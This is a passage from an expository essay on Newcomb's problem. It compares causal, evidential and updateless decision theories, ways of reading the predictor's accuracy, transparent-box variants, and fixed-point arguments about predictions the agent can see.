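It also matters whether the forecast's accuracy comes from shared causes. In the program of Di Lavore and colleagues, it comes instead from line 3. If we set the choice by hand, by changing line 2 to "choice ← both", line 3 deletes the forecast that doesn't match and the payoff is still $1. To get the two-boxer's result, we would have to take the odds of the forecast after line 3, which are even, and only then change the choice. Setting an act by hand therefore favours two-boxing only if the model allows the forecast to differ from the act.

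Sjölander also applies the operation to the equation for *D*, supposing that a policy-maker could decide which theory everyone follows. We delete this equation and set *D* to CDT or to EDT. If the agents' beliefs are correct and the predictor is accurate enough, everyone takes both boxes under CDT and one box under EDT. *D* also appears in the equation for *F*, so the forecast can change too. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing under CDT, minus the same probability under EDT. The average payoff under CDT minus the average under EDT is *x* − *z*Δ, so CDT does better only if Δ is below *x*/*z*, which is 0.001 here. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing for 99% of agents under CDT and for 1% under EDT, the average payoff is $11,000 under CDT and $990,000 under EDT. These are the amounts that EDT calculates for the two acts.

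The same equations and the same operation therefore support opposite advice, because the forecast stays fixed under "if I took one box" but not under "if I were the kind of agent who takes one box." A two-boxer can accept both results. She will say that she would have been better off with a different theory, but that she is now choosing between boxes rather than between theories.

### Weighting the two comparisons

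Kment's rule judges an act by worlds that match ours in everything the decision does not causally affect. If those facts already determine the act, no world that matches ours in all of them contains the other act. Arif Ahmed devised a bet that shows why this is a problem. You may raise your arm or leave it down, and you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine which you will do. The bet concerns the proposition that they determine you will leave it down.

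| | Determined to leave it down | Not so determined |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Leave it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

CDT in its usual form holds the past and the laws fixed, so raising the arm is $9 better in either column. But anyone who raises the arm was not determined to leave it down and so loses $1, while anyone who leaves it down wins $1. Winning the $10 would require raising the arm despite being determined to leave it down, which is impossible. Ahmed and Kment agree that you should leave your arm down.

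Kment infers that we should assess an act on the assumption that it is compatible with the facts we cannot affect. The value of an act then comes out as a weighted average:

U(*X*) = *w* × (evidential value if the act is determined) + (1 − *w*) × (causal value if it is not)

The weight *w* is the probability that facts beyond the agent's influence determine whether she does *X*, given that *X* is compatible with them. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who is certain that these facts determine her choice should take one box, even if the predictor sometimes errs, while an agent who is certain that they don't should take both.

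For agents in between, Kment says only that the answer depends on their probabilities. A simple case suggests that the answer is usually one box. Suppose *w* is the same for both acts, as it is for someone who thinks them equally likely if her act is determined, and the predictor is right 99% of the time in the determined cases. One-boxing has an evidential lead of $979,000, and two-boxing has a causal lead of $1,000. One-boxing wins if *w* × 979,000 is greater than (1 − *w*) × 1,000, that is, when *w* exceeds about 0.1%. Under these assumptions, an agent should take both boxes only if she is almost certain that her choice is undetermined.

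### The Meta-Newcomb problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a variant in 2001 that separates these readings further, and Johnson (2025) reproduces it in the slides *Newcomb's Paradox*. The boxes are the usual ones, but the predictor moves before the agent chooses only about half the time. When it moves first, it forecasts the choice and fills the opaque box accordingly. Otherwise it waits, watches the choice, and puts the million in only if the agent takes just the opaque box. A meta-predictor with an excellent record of predicting both the predictor and the agent tells the agent that either she takes both boxes and the predictor moves after her, or she takes only the opaque box and the predictor has already moved.

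Let *E* mean that the predictor has already moved. The message is then *A* ↔ *E*. It is truth-functional, so the truth values in a single row of the truth table determine whether it is true. It rules out some rows but includes no claim about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose that the message is true, that early forecasts are right 99% of the time, and that a predictor who watches is never wrong.

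The material reading is as useless as before. If the agent takes one box, then "if she takes both, the predictor moves late" and "if she takes both, the predictor has already moved" are both true.

Suppose we add the message to the theory and ask what holds in every model. Taking both boxes then implies a late move, an empty box and exactly $1,000. Taking one box implies an early move, and $1,000,000 unless the forecast was wrong. This favours one box if the predictor is perfect, but if it is fallible, one-boxing may pay nothing, so the approach again favours neither choice.

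The conditional probabilities favour one box by $990,000 to $1,000. Adding an "observe" line for the message to Di Lavore and colleagues' program would have the same effect. Fourny's assumption also favours one box. If the agent had taken both, the predictor would have known, whether by foreseeing the choice or by waiting to see it, and the opaque box would have been empty.

More strangely, the readings that hold the past fixed can make CDT itself favour one box when the agent is unsure whether the predictor has already moved. Let *e* be her probability that it has. If it has, the contents are fixed, and taking both boxes gains $1,000 more than taking one. If it has not, the contents depend causally on what she does, and taking one box gains $999,000 more than taking both. The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore (1 − *e*) × $1,000,000 − $1,000. Before the message, *e* is about one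 half, so CDT favours one box by roughly $499,000.

After the message, *e* must equal the probability that she takes one box. If *t* is her probability of taking both, one-boxing now looks better by *t* × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is zero when *t* is 0.001. Becoming certain of either act therefore gives her a reason to prefer the other. If she is sure that she will take both boxes, the predictor must still be waiting, and one box looks better by $999,000. If she is sure that she will take one box, the predictor must have moved already, and both boxes look better by $1,000.

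The structural equations give the same result. The message only narrows down which agents and predictors may be present. It does not become an equation, because it does not describe a cause, so setting the act by hand can produce a case in which the message would have been false. The message would help a causal agent if it were a subjunctive claim that the predictor would have waited if she had taken both boxes, since the timing would then vary with the act in the worlds she compares.

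Holding the past fixed thus settles what to compare, but the recommendation still depends on how likely the agent thinks each act is, which the story doesn't specify. Kment's rule has the same problem if the agent is certain that her act is undetermined, but it recommends taking one box if she is certain that her act is determined.

| Reading | "If I took both boxes, the opaque box would be empty" in Newcomb's problem | Act in Newcomb's problem | Act in the Meta-Newcomb problem |
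|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | True unless she takes both and the box is full | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| True in every model | True if the predictor is perfect, false if it can err | One box if the predictor is perfect, otherwise no recommendation | One box if the predictor is perfect, otherwise no recommendation |
| Conditional probability, including "observe" | Has probability 0.99 with a 99% predictor | One box | One box |
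| Closest world, past contents kept | True only if the box is in fact empty | Both boxes | One box if *t* is above 0.001, both if below |
| Closest world, predictor kept right | True | One box | One box |
| Intervention on the act | True only if the box is in fact empty | Both boxes | One box if *t* is above 0.001, both if below |
| Kment's weighting, act certainly determined | Has probability 0.99 with a 99% predictor | One box | One box |
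| Kment's weighting, act certainly undetermined | True only if the box is in fact empty | Both boxes | One box if *t* is above 0.001, both if below |

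## Whether the story leaves the probabilities and causes unspecified

The calculations for a fallible predictor have so far assumed that it is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both, but many versions of the story specify only that it is nearly always right. According to Neal, the philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that this lack of detail leaves the solution indeterminate.

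### Accuracy about each kind of player

Suppose 1,000 people play and 990 of them take both boxes. A predictor that says "two boxes" every time, without examining anyone, is 99% accurate. But all ten one-boxers get nothing, while each two-boxer gets $1,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) usually favours taking one box against a 99% accurate predictor, but here it favours taking both.

Another predictor might also make ten mistakes in 1,000 games, all of them about two-boxers. Every one-boxer then gets $1,000,000, and the two-boxers get about $11,100 on average. EDT now favours taking one box, although the overall accuracy is the same.

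Let *R*₁ be the predictor's accuracy about one-boxers and *R*₂ its accuracy about two-boxers. The expected payoff is $1,000,000 × *R*₁ for one-boxing and $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *R*₂) for two-boxing, so one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when *R*₁ + *R*₂ is greater than 1.001. A predictor that always says "two boxes" has accuracies of 0 and 1, which add up to 1. Any predictor that ignores the players gets the same total, even if it tosses a coin. If such a predictor forecasts one-boxing more often, its accuracy about one-boxers rises and its accuracy about two-boxers falls by the same amount. Unlike overall accuracy, a total above 1 therefore indicates skill.

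The philosopher Robert Stalnaker says he made a similar assumption when he first heard of the problem. He thought it obvious that almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could forecast that choice every time and be right about 90% of the time. He later acknowledged that he was wrong about what people choose.

The usual fix is to require the same accuracy *R* for one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal considers this natural because it depends on the predictor's skill, not on how many people choose each option. One-boxing then has the higher expected payoff if *R* is above 0.5005, the threshold Gardner's correspondents found.

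A description can also state a different accuracy for each choice. In a 1992 experiment with 40 participants, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky did this. They told participants that a computer program had predicted their choices, and that 92% of those who chose only the second box had found the prize in it, compared with 17% of those who chose both. The stated accuracy was therefore 92% for people who chose one box and 83% for people who chose both. The program did not exist, but the description gave a probability for each outcome of each choice. Sixty-five percent of the participants took one box.

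Intuitions may change if the predictor's accuracy differs greatly between one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal imagines a predictor that is right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. The expected payoffs are $200,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, so EDT recommends taking one box, which means giving up a certain $1,000 and having an 80% chance of getting nothing. He wonders whether people who profess EDT would do this.

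### Two games in one story

Wolpert and Benford argue that the story would still be incomplete if it stated the predictor's accuracy. They claim that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games, because they disagree about which probabilities the agent controls.

Let *y* be the agent's choice and *g* the predictor's forecast. The joint distribution P(*y*, *g*) gives a probability to each of the four combinations of choice and forecast. We can factor it in two ways:

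P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) × P(*y*)

P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y* | *g*) × P(*g*)

Both equations hold for any joint distribution. Wolpert and Benford turn each one into a game by specifying which player sets each factor. They name the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist.

In Fearful's game, the predictor sets P(*g* | *y*), its accuracy for each choice, and the agent sets P(*y*). Suppose the accuracy is 0.9 for both choices, and let *z* be the probability that the agent takes one box. The expected payoff is $900,000 × *z* + $101,000 × (1 − *z*), which is highest when *z* is 1, so the agent should take one box.

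In Realist's game, the predictor sets P(*g*) and the agent sets P(*y* | *g*). The agent does not know the forecast, so she must choose with the same probabilities whatever it is. She cannot change *s*, the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, so taking both boxes earns her $1,000 more than taking one, as in the earlier calculation for causal decision theory (CDT).

In a diagram of influences, Fearful's game has an arrow from the choice to the forecast. Realist's game has no arrow between them, because her probabilities do not vary with the forecast.

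Wolpert and Benford then prove that the agent and the predictor cannot have the powers that both games give them. Suppose the predictor has fixed its accuracy at 0.9, and the agent tries to take one box with probability 0.5 regardless of the forecast. These two numbers determine the whole joint distribution:

| | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: one-boxing | 0.45 | 0.05 |
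| Forecast: two-boxing | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. When it does, the agent takes one box with probability 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. When it forecasts two-boxing, she takes one box with probability only 0.1. She wanted the probability to be 0.5 in both cases, but the predictor's accuracy makes this impossible.

The same happens with other numbers. The odds of one-boxing against two-boxing are *Rz* / ((1 − *R*)(1 − *z*)) after a forecast of one-boxing, and (1 − *R*)*z* / (*R*(1 − *z*)) after a forecast of two-boxing. If the agent's choice is independent of the forecast, these odds must be equal. That requires *R*² = (1 − *R*)², so *R* must be 0.5 and the predictor has no skill. The only exceptions are *z* = 0, where the agent is certain to take both boxes, and *z* = 1, where the agent is certain to take one. In each case, one column of the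 table is empty.

Even then, she does not have exactly the powers that Realist's game gives her. If the predictor's accuracy is 0.9, it forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.9 when she is certain to take one box and 0.1 when she is certain to take both. Her strategy therefore determines P(*g*), which the predictor sets by itself in Realist's game.

The conflict also arises if we start from Realist's side. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability 0.5 after either forecast. The predictor is then right about one-boxers with probability *s* and about two-boxers with probability 1 − *s*. These probabilities add up to 1, so the agent's way of choosing leaves the predictor with no skill.

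A shorter proof uses the symmetry of probabilistic independence. If learning the forecast does not change the probability of each choice, then learning the choice does not change the probability of each forecast, so the predictor has no skill. But this proof assumes both choices have probability above zero. Without that assumption, it would wrongly exclude an agent who is certain to take one box or certain to take both.

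Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is not properly posed until it specifies which game the agent is playing. Each game has a unique answer, and in each the dominance principle agrees with maximizing expected payoff. They consider it irrelevant whether prediction is perfect, since the apparent conflict between the two principles arises for any accuracy above 0.5.

Like the three-letter theory, Wolpert and Benford's formulas fit a predictor that observes the choice first. In that case, Realist has to believe that she can hide her choice completely, so that the predictor can only guess. They say that one could use this reversed version to argue for one of the games, but they do not do so.

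### Whether two-boxers have to play Realist's game

The proof is correct, but it resolves the dispute only if two-boxers believe what Realist believes. Neal argues that they don't have to, citing Lewis's 1981 account of causal decision theory.

He takes the predictor's skill to be the defining feature of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor has any skill, the forecast and the choice are probabilistically dependent. In Realist's game they are independent, so he concludes that it is not a version of Newcomb's problem.

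The next premise is that two things can be probabilistically dependent without either causing the other. Suppose that half of the population has a trait, and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for exactly these people. If 90% of the people with the trait take one box and 10% of the others do, we get the probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05 in the table above. The trait explains why the forecast tends to match the choice, and nobody's choice affects the forecast.

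The last premise is that CDT requires only causal independence. In the passage that Neal quotes, Lewis insists on "unconditional credences", the probabilities that the agent gives to the possible causal set-ups before treating her act as evidence about them. In the example with the trait, the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.5, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. This calculation uses the same table as Fearful's and does not require the choice to be probabilistically independent of the forecast.

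The joint distribution does not contain all the causal information needed to apply CDT, because a different causal story can produce the same table. Suppose the predictor watches the agent through a faulty camera, mistakes the choice 10% of the time, and fills the box afterwards. If half of the players take one box, the probabilities are again 0.45 and 0.05. But the choice now affects what is in the box, so the expected value under CDT is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

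Newcomb's story supplies only part of this information. It rules out the camera, because the predictor acts first and the choice cannot affect the past, but it leaves out what makes the forecast match the choice. Adding that detail would not change what CDT recommends to someone who cannot influence the contents of the box, since two-boxing is then $1,000 better whatever the common cause is.

Wolpert and Benford say that their resolution does not need the concept of causality, but this is doubtful. Saying that the agent "sets" P(*y*) while P(*g* | *y*) stays fixed assumes that the probabilities of the forecasts would change if she chose differently. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether to compare the options this way. The proof shows that we cannot hold both the predictor's accuracy and the probability of each forecast fixed while the act varies, but it does not establish which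 to hold fixed. In the example with the trait, we know all the probabilities and relevant causes, and EDT and CDT still give opposite advice.

### A predictor that someone could build

The philosopher J. L. Mackie objected more strongly in 1977, claiming that there is "no conceivable kind of situation" that fits everything the story naturally seems to intend. José Luis Bermúdez was not convinced that Mackie had covered every possibility, but he challenged people who use the problem against EDT to describe a case fully, including how a rational agent could come to have the required conditional probabilities.

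Neal responds to the challenge by listing 13 conditions and describing a predictor meant to satisfy them. The participants are humans drawn from a group in which some take one box and some take both. The predictor examines them without disturbing their thinking, then fills the boxes. The participants then have ample time to deliberate and may change their minds. They play once and care only about the money they receive.

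Two of the conditions are harder to meet. The predictor must have the same accuracy *R* for both choices, as judged by an outside observer. What a participant knows about herself must not change her probability that the forecast is right, given her choice. Neal allows small departures from both conditions.

A story by Viger, Hefer and Viger shows how a predictor can be accurate while the condition on private knowledge fails. Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99% of the time, asks one contestant only one question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant's fellow students scoff at one-boxing, so she can infer that nearly all such students take both boxes and that the opaque box is therefore empty. Taking only the opaque box would give her no evidence that it contains the million, so Neal does not count her situation as a Newcomb problem.

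His own predictor also sorts people into categories, using facts such as where they were born, how tall they are and whether they have taken a philosophy course. In one of his examples there are two categories:

| | Share of the population | Members who take one box |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 80% | 5% |
| Category 2 | 20% | 55% |

The obvious method is to forecast what most members of a person's category do. This is right for 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. The predictor can make the two accuracies equal, at about 77.0%, by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in category 2 and for a random 13.9% of category 1. In another example with three categories, the best equal accuracy is 70.7%. Both equal accuracies are far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to favour one box.

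Levi's point applies to this population too. Since 85% of its members take both boxes, a predictor with no skill that always says "two boxes" has an overall accuracy of 85%, compared with 77% for the predictor that examines people and equalizes its accuracy.

To make these forecasts, the predictor has to know how often people in each category take one box. It cannot rely on asking them, because people often choose differently when real money is involved. Neal therefore imagines an unscrupulous predictor that tells a sample of people that it already has accuracy *R*, perhaps with the help of bribed witnesses, and observes what they choose. If their choices make accuracy *R* possible, the claim will be true for later participants. Otherwise the predictor tries again with a lower *R*.

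In effect, the predictor is searching for a fixed point, an announced accuracy that it can achieve when people respond to the announcement. There might not be a useful one. People who hear "70%" might behave in a way that limits the accuracy to 65%, people who hear "65%" might limit it to 60%, and so on down to 50%. Neal thinks a fixed point above 50.05% is quite likely, but he acknowledges this is an empirical question.

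### What the participant may know

Participants must also not know too much about the prediction method. In the example with two categories, a participant who knows that she belongs to category 2 and how the predictor treats that category knows that the opaque box is full. Her choice then gives her no evidence about what is in the box, even though the predictor is still 77% accurate overall.

The condition on private knowledge holds exactly if she has no idea which category she is in. This is plausible when the categories depend on something like brain volume or a gene variant. Her probability that the forecast is right, given either choice, then equals the predictor's accuracy for that choice, *R*.

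If she knows her category but not how its members tend to choose, her probability that the forecast is right depends on what else she believes. Neal calculates this probability in several cases for a predictor with an accuracy of 0.7. If there are two categories of equal size and she has no reason to expect their members to behave differently, it is also 0.7. If she knows that one category contains 80% of the population, it is about 0.717 if she is in the larger category and 0.631 if she is in the smaller one. In a case where she has prior opinions about how each category tends to choose, it falls as low as 0.287.

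Real people know a great deal about themselves, including how their deliberation is going. A participant who thinks of an unusual argument for taking both boxes may doubt that a predictor using broad categories has foreseen it. Neal suggests that the predictor could keep its categories secret or use narrower ones, but he does not claim this would always work. He says his argument requires only that such a situation be easy to imagine.

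This is a good answer to Bermúdez's challenge but only a partial answer to Mackie, who was discussing a highly accurate predictor. Nozick also considered it crucial that the predictor is almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if it were right only 60% of the time. If near-certainty is part of the intended story, a predictor that is right 77% of the time does not fit it.

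### The case for taking both boxes

Neal argues that people should take both boxes when the predictor uses categories. He builds up to this with an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, based on what most of the population would do. Participants might learn that 80% of the population would choose the same option, but not which option.

Suppose a participant thinks at first that either majority is equally likely, and considers herself typical. If she takes one box, her probability that the majority takes one box becomes

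(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

By the same reasoning, if she takes both boxes, she becomes 80% confident that the majority takes both. She therefore considers the forecast 80% likely to be right whichever choice she makes. EDT recommends taking one box, which has an expected payoff of $800,000, compared with $201,000 for taking both.

Yet this predictor, like the one that always predicts "two boxes", makes the same prediction for everyone. It is right about those who choose with the majority and wrong about everyone else. All participants find the same amount in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and one-boxers cannot object that two-boxers end up poorer. One-boxers expect to be richer than two-boxers only because each person takes her own choice as a sign of what most people choose.

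In the version with categories, one-boxers do tend to leave with more money, so the argument needs another step. Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. Any of these differences might help explain why the forecasts tend to be right. He argues that a participant who knew all the causal connections should take both boxes whatever those connections were, so she should also take both when she does not know them.

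Arif Ahmed rejects this kind of inference because the participant's choice is evidence about the box before she learns the causal details, but not afterwards. He sees nothing wrong with different choices being rational in the two situations, and says that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT. His objection seems logically sound, but the impersonal problem still poses a difficulty for one-boxers. They must either take one box there too or explain why equally strong evidence should count only when the forecast is personal.

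### Near-perfect prediction by simulation

Neal believes that a predictor with much higher accuracy, such as 99.99%, would have to simulate the participant's thoughts and surroundings in detail, because her choice might depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or whether her pencil breaks. He assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its processes work rather than what it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation would be conscious, so the participant could not tell while deliberating whether she was the real person or the simulation.

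Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the real person or the simulation. If she is the real person, choosing one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. CDT therefore favours one box by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. EDT also favours one box.

This result holds only if the simulated participant cares about what the real one receives, and Neal thinks she would. If she does not, CDT again recommends taking both boxes. He would also treat a simulation without consciousness the same way as a prediction based on categories.

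The best strategy can also depend on the details of the simulation. If the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, and the participant can randomize, the participant does best by taking one box with a probability of about 99.983%. This earns an average of eight cents more than always taking one box.

Such a predictor may be impossible to build. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person's physical state, and nobody knows whether an imperfect copy would be good enough. A predictor could easily copy an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer, but Neal regards that as a different problem, because the standard problem is about human decisions.

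Simulation also conflicts with Neal's own condition that a participant in the standard problem is sure the predictor has already filled the boxes. Someone who might be the simulation cannot be sure of this. Neal accepts that a Newcomb problem with near-perfect accuracy is impossible if we insist on the condition, which brings him close to Mackie's view. If we relax it, we have to specify how the predictor works, because on his assumptions CDT recommends taking both boxes against a predictor that uses categories and one box against a predictor that runs a single simulation.

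## Predictions of a policy, and predictions the agent can see

In most of the games so far, the agent knows nothing about the forecast when she chooses. If she can see it, or something that reveals it, she can react to it, so the predictor has to forecast her reaction to its own forecast.

We can treat the agent in such games as a policy *f*, a function that takes each possible forecast to the act she performs if the predictor makes that forecast. As with the neighbour's guesses about Max, the correct forecasts are the fixed points of *f*.

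In the standard problem, the opaque box hides the forecast from the agent, so her choice does not depend on it and *f* is constant. The only fixed point is the forecast that matches her policy, either "one-boxing" or "two-boxing". With a perfect predictor, each policy therefore has exactly one consistent history, and these two histories are the two models of the three-letter theory.

### Transparent boxes

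Now suppose that both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box, so the agent can infer the forecast by seeing whether the box is full. She has four possible policies.

| Policy | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Histories in which the forecast is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Takes one | Takes one | One: full box, $1,000,000 |
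| Always two-box | Takes both | Takes both | One: empty box, $1,000 |
| Do as predicted | Takes one | Takes both | Two: full box, $1,000,000, or empty box, $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | Takes both | Takes one | None |

An agent who does as predicted makes any prediction come true, so the story does not determine what she finds in the box. The Truth-teller has the same defect, and a problem with this defect fails the second test for being well-posed. If the agent instead does the opposite of what was predicted, every prediction is false, as in the Liar, and the problem fails the first test.

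Even a predictor that is allowed a few errors can be impossible for some agents. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, consider a predictor that fills the box in 99% of the cases where the agent takes one box and leaves it empty in 99% of the cases where she takes both. If she always does the opposite of what it predicts, it is wrong every time, so it cannot have the stated accuracy.

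The philosopher Meacham bans policies of doing the opposite of what was predicted. This removes the contradiction, but it is hard to see what would enforce the ban, since the agent only has to look at the box and do the opposite of what its contents indicate. The ban also leaves two possible histories for an agent who does as predicted.

### Forecasting the response to a full box

MacDermott and colleagues prefer a different repair, taken from earlier writers. The predictor fills the box if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box *on seeing it full*. The agent's policy determines the forecast, the forecast determines the contents, and the contents together with the policy determine the act.

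The table below gives the result of each policy. For the last column, I assume the predictor correctly predicts the response to a full box with probability 0.99, whichever policy the agent has.

| Policy | History with a perfect predictor | Payoff | Average payoff with a 99% predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Full box, takes one | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | Empty box, takes both | $1,000 | $11,000 |
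| Do as predicted | Full box, takes one | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Do the opposite | Empty box, takes one | $0 | $10,010 |

Every policy now has exactly one outcome or distribution over outcomes. The agent who does the opposite would take both boxes if the second box were full, so the predictor leaves it empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

MacDermott and colleagues explain the repair with a mechanised causal graph. In such a graph, every ordinary variable has a second variable, its mechanism, which sets its probabilities. The mechanism of the agent's decision is her decision rule. If the forecast depends on the decision and she can see the forecast, the arrows form a cycle between the two. If the forecast depends on the decision rule instead, there is no cycle, and we can combine any probabilities for the forecast given the rule with any probabilities for the decision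 given the forecast. They recommend modelling accurate predictions in general as depending on the decision rule.

The repair does not settle what an agent should do once she sees the million. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because she then gets an extra $1,000. EDT agrees if the predictor can err, because her choice gives her no further evidence about a box she can see into. If the predictor is perfect, EDT makes no recommendation, because the probability of seeing a full box and taking both is zero.

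Agents who reason this way against the 99% predictor usually find the second box empty, and they average $11,000. If they could bind themselves in advance to take only the second box whenever it is full, they would average $990,010, so MacDermott and colleagues expect them to accept any chance to do so. According to some theories, the agent should act as she would have bound herself to act. These "updateless" theories rank whole decision rules without first considering what the agent has seen. Even CDT recommends one-boxing in its updateless form, because intervening on the decision rule changes the forecast. Two-boxers can answer this as they answered Sjölander's comparison of decision theories, since an agent looking at a full box is choosing between boxes, not rules.

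The drawback of this repair is that the predictor no longer forecasts the actual act. In the last row of the table, it correctly forecasts that the agent would take both boxes if the second were full, but she actually takes only one. Someone who compared the forecast with the act would count this as a mistake.

The predictor's accuracy is also harder to establish. If the predictor is perfect, everybody who finds a full box takes one box. But the people who find an empty box never face a full one, so a record of past games cannot show whether the forecasts about them were right. Those forecasts are about what they would have done with a full box, so to check them we need either a way to evaluate such conditionals or direct access to the people's policies. If the agent is a computer program, we might run a copy with a full box as its input.

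There is also more than one way to repair the problem. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, an online post, compares this version with one in which the predictor examines the response to an *empty* box, and leaves the box empty if and only if it forecasts that the agent would then take both. The best policy is now to take one box if the second is empty and both if it is full. The predictor fills the box because the agent would take only one if it were empty, and she then takes both and gets $1,001,000. Always one-boxing still pays $1,000,000, and the other two policies pay $1,000. When the boxes are transparent, a complete description of the problem must therefore specify which of the agent's possible responses the predictor examines, because the best policy depends on it.

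### Choosing among consistent predictions

Suppose we keep the original rule, under which the predictor forecasts the act itself, and add a rule for cases where two forecasts would be correct. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that a predictor in this position can control the agent by choosing among the consistent possibilities. With the agent who does as predicted, either forecast would be correct, so the predictor can bring about the act it prefers. A predictor that wants to save money forecasts that she will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. She takes both, and the game costs it $1,000. A generous predictor forecasts that she will take only the opaque box and fills it, and she takes only that box.

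The agent has some control too, because she chooses how to respond to each forecast. If she always takes one box, only one forecast is consistent, and both the stingy predictor and the generous one have to give her the million. If she instead does whatever is predicted, she still gets the million from the generous predictor but gets $999,000 less from the stingy one. An agent who does not know which predictor she faces therefore has a reason to choose a policy with a single fixed point.

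Demski and Garrabrant conclude that if the agent would do the opposite of any forecast, the predictor is either inaccurate or does not share its forecast. But the model then has to include the case where no forecast is shared. Suppose the predictor covers the box when no visible forecast would be correct, and then fills it according to what the agent does on seeing a cover. Her policy now needs a third entry, for what she does when the box is covered. If she does the opposite of any forecast she sees but takes one box when there is a cover, she finds the million.

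When there are more than two possible acts, fewer than half of all policies have exactly one fixed point, that is, one forecast that remains correct when the agent sees it. With three acts, there are 27 ways to respond to a forecast. Eight of them leave no correct forecast, 12 leave exactly one, and seven leave two or three. A problem in which the agent sees the forecast therefore usually needs a rule for when no forecast is correct and another for when several are, unless the predictor forecasts the response to one particular observation.

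### What a predictor learns about a coin-flipper

An agent can also leave her choice to chance. *How to formalize predictors*, an online post, lists three things that the predictor might learn about someone who flips a coin to decide:

1. The odds, here 50:50.
2. A sample act, drawn with the same odds as the real one but separately from it.
3. The act that the coin will in fact produce.

In the standard problem with an opaque box, the second and third accounts lead to the same average payoff. Let *q* be the probability that the agent takes both boxes. On either account the box is full with probability 1 − *q*, and she collects the extra $1,000 with probability *q*, so she averages

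1,000,000 × (1 − *q*) + 1,000 × *q*.

This is highest when *q* is 0, but the possible histories depend on how the predictor works. If it draws a sample, a coin-flipper may leave with $1,001,000 or with nothing, whereas if it foresees how the coin lands, she gets either $1,000,000 or $1,000.

The averages also differ in other games. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper, Death goes to the city where he predicts a man will be, and the man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. If the man decides by tossing a coin, he survives half the time when Death knows only a sample of what the coin might produce, but always dies when Death foresees the actual result. One commenter on the post suggests that the right account depends on the predictor's powers, because a predictor who has already watched the whole history of the universe can foresee a coin toss, but one who can only read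 minds cannot.

On the first account the predictor knows *q* exactly, and its rule for filling the box may depend on the exact value. Suppose it fills the box unless the probability of two-boxing is exactly 1. As long as *q* is below 1, the million is certainly there and the expected payoff is

1,000,000 + 1,000 × *q*.

An agent who takes both boxes with probability 0.9 averages $1,000,900, and one who does so with probability 0.999 averages $1,000,999. The average keeps rising with *q* until *q* reaches 1, where it drops to $1,000. No policy is best, because for any *q* below 1 there is a higher one that is also below 1. Every policy fixes a distribution over outcomes, so the story passes the second test, but it fails the fourth.

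The post gives this as a reason to prefer the second account. A commenter disagrees, because a decision theory could rank the policies correctly even where none is best. The commenter seems right, since "choose a *q* close to 1" is useful advice and a theory that gives it has not failed. But the problem then has no specific choice as its answer, and most arguments about Newcomb's problem assume that it has one.

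A jump in the predictor's rule does not always remove the best policy. Nozick's own rule, that the box is empty if the predictor forecasts a random choice, also depends on whether *q* is exactly 0. The agent gets $1,000,000 if she is certain to take one box and at most $1,000 otherwise, so one-boxing is best.

The author of *How to formalize predictors* adds that a predictor can sample repeatedly and so learn nearly as much as the exact odds would reveal. Suppose it draws *n* samples and leaves the box empty only if all of them are two-boxing. The expected payoff is then

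1,000,000 × (1 − *q*ⁿ) + 1,000 × *q*.

The agent's average payoff changes smoothly with *q* and has a maximum for every *n*. With one sample, she should always take one box. With 100 samples, she should take both boxes about 89% of the time, for an average of about $1,000,881. The best *q* approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, but she has no best policy only if the predictor's knowledge is infinitely precise.

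### Announced probabilities

A predictor may also announce a probability and let the agent react to it. Economists studied such predictions long before they came up for Newcomb's problem, because a published forecast of prices or votes can change what people do. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani investigated whether a public prediction could prove correct if people believed it. They and Herbert Simon, who wrote on the same question that year, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to argue that it could.

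For a single probability, the argument is elementary. Let *p* be the announced probability that the agent will take one box, and let *f*(*p*) be the probability that she does so after hearing the announcement. Suppose *f* is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. At *p* = 0, the difference *f*(*p*) − *p* is zero or positive, because *f*(0) cannot be negative. At *p* = 1, it is zero or negative, because *f*(1) cannot exceed 1. A continuous quantity cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero, so *f*(*p*) = *p* for at least one *p*. If the predictor announces that value, the announcement is correct.

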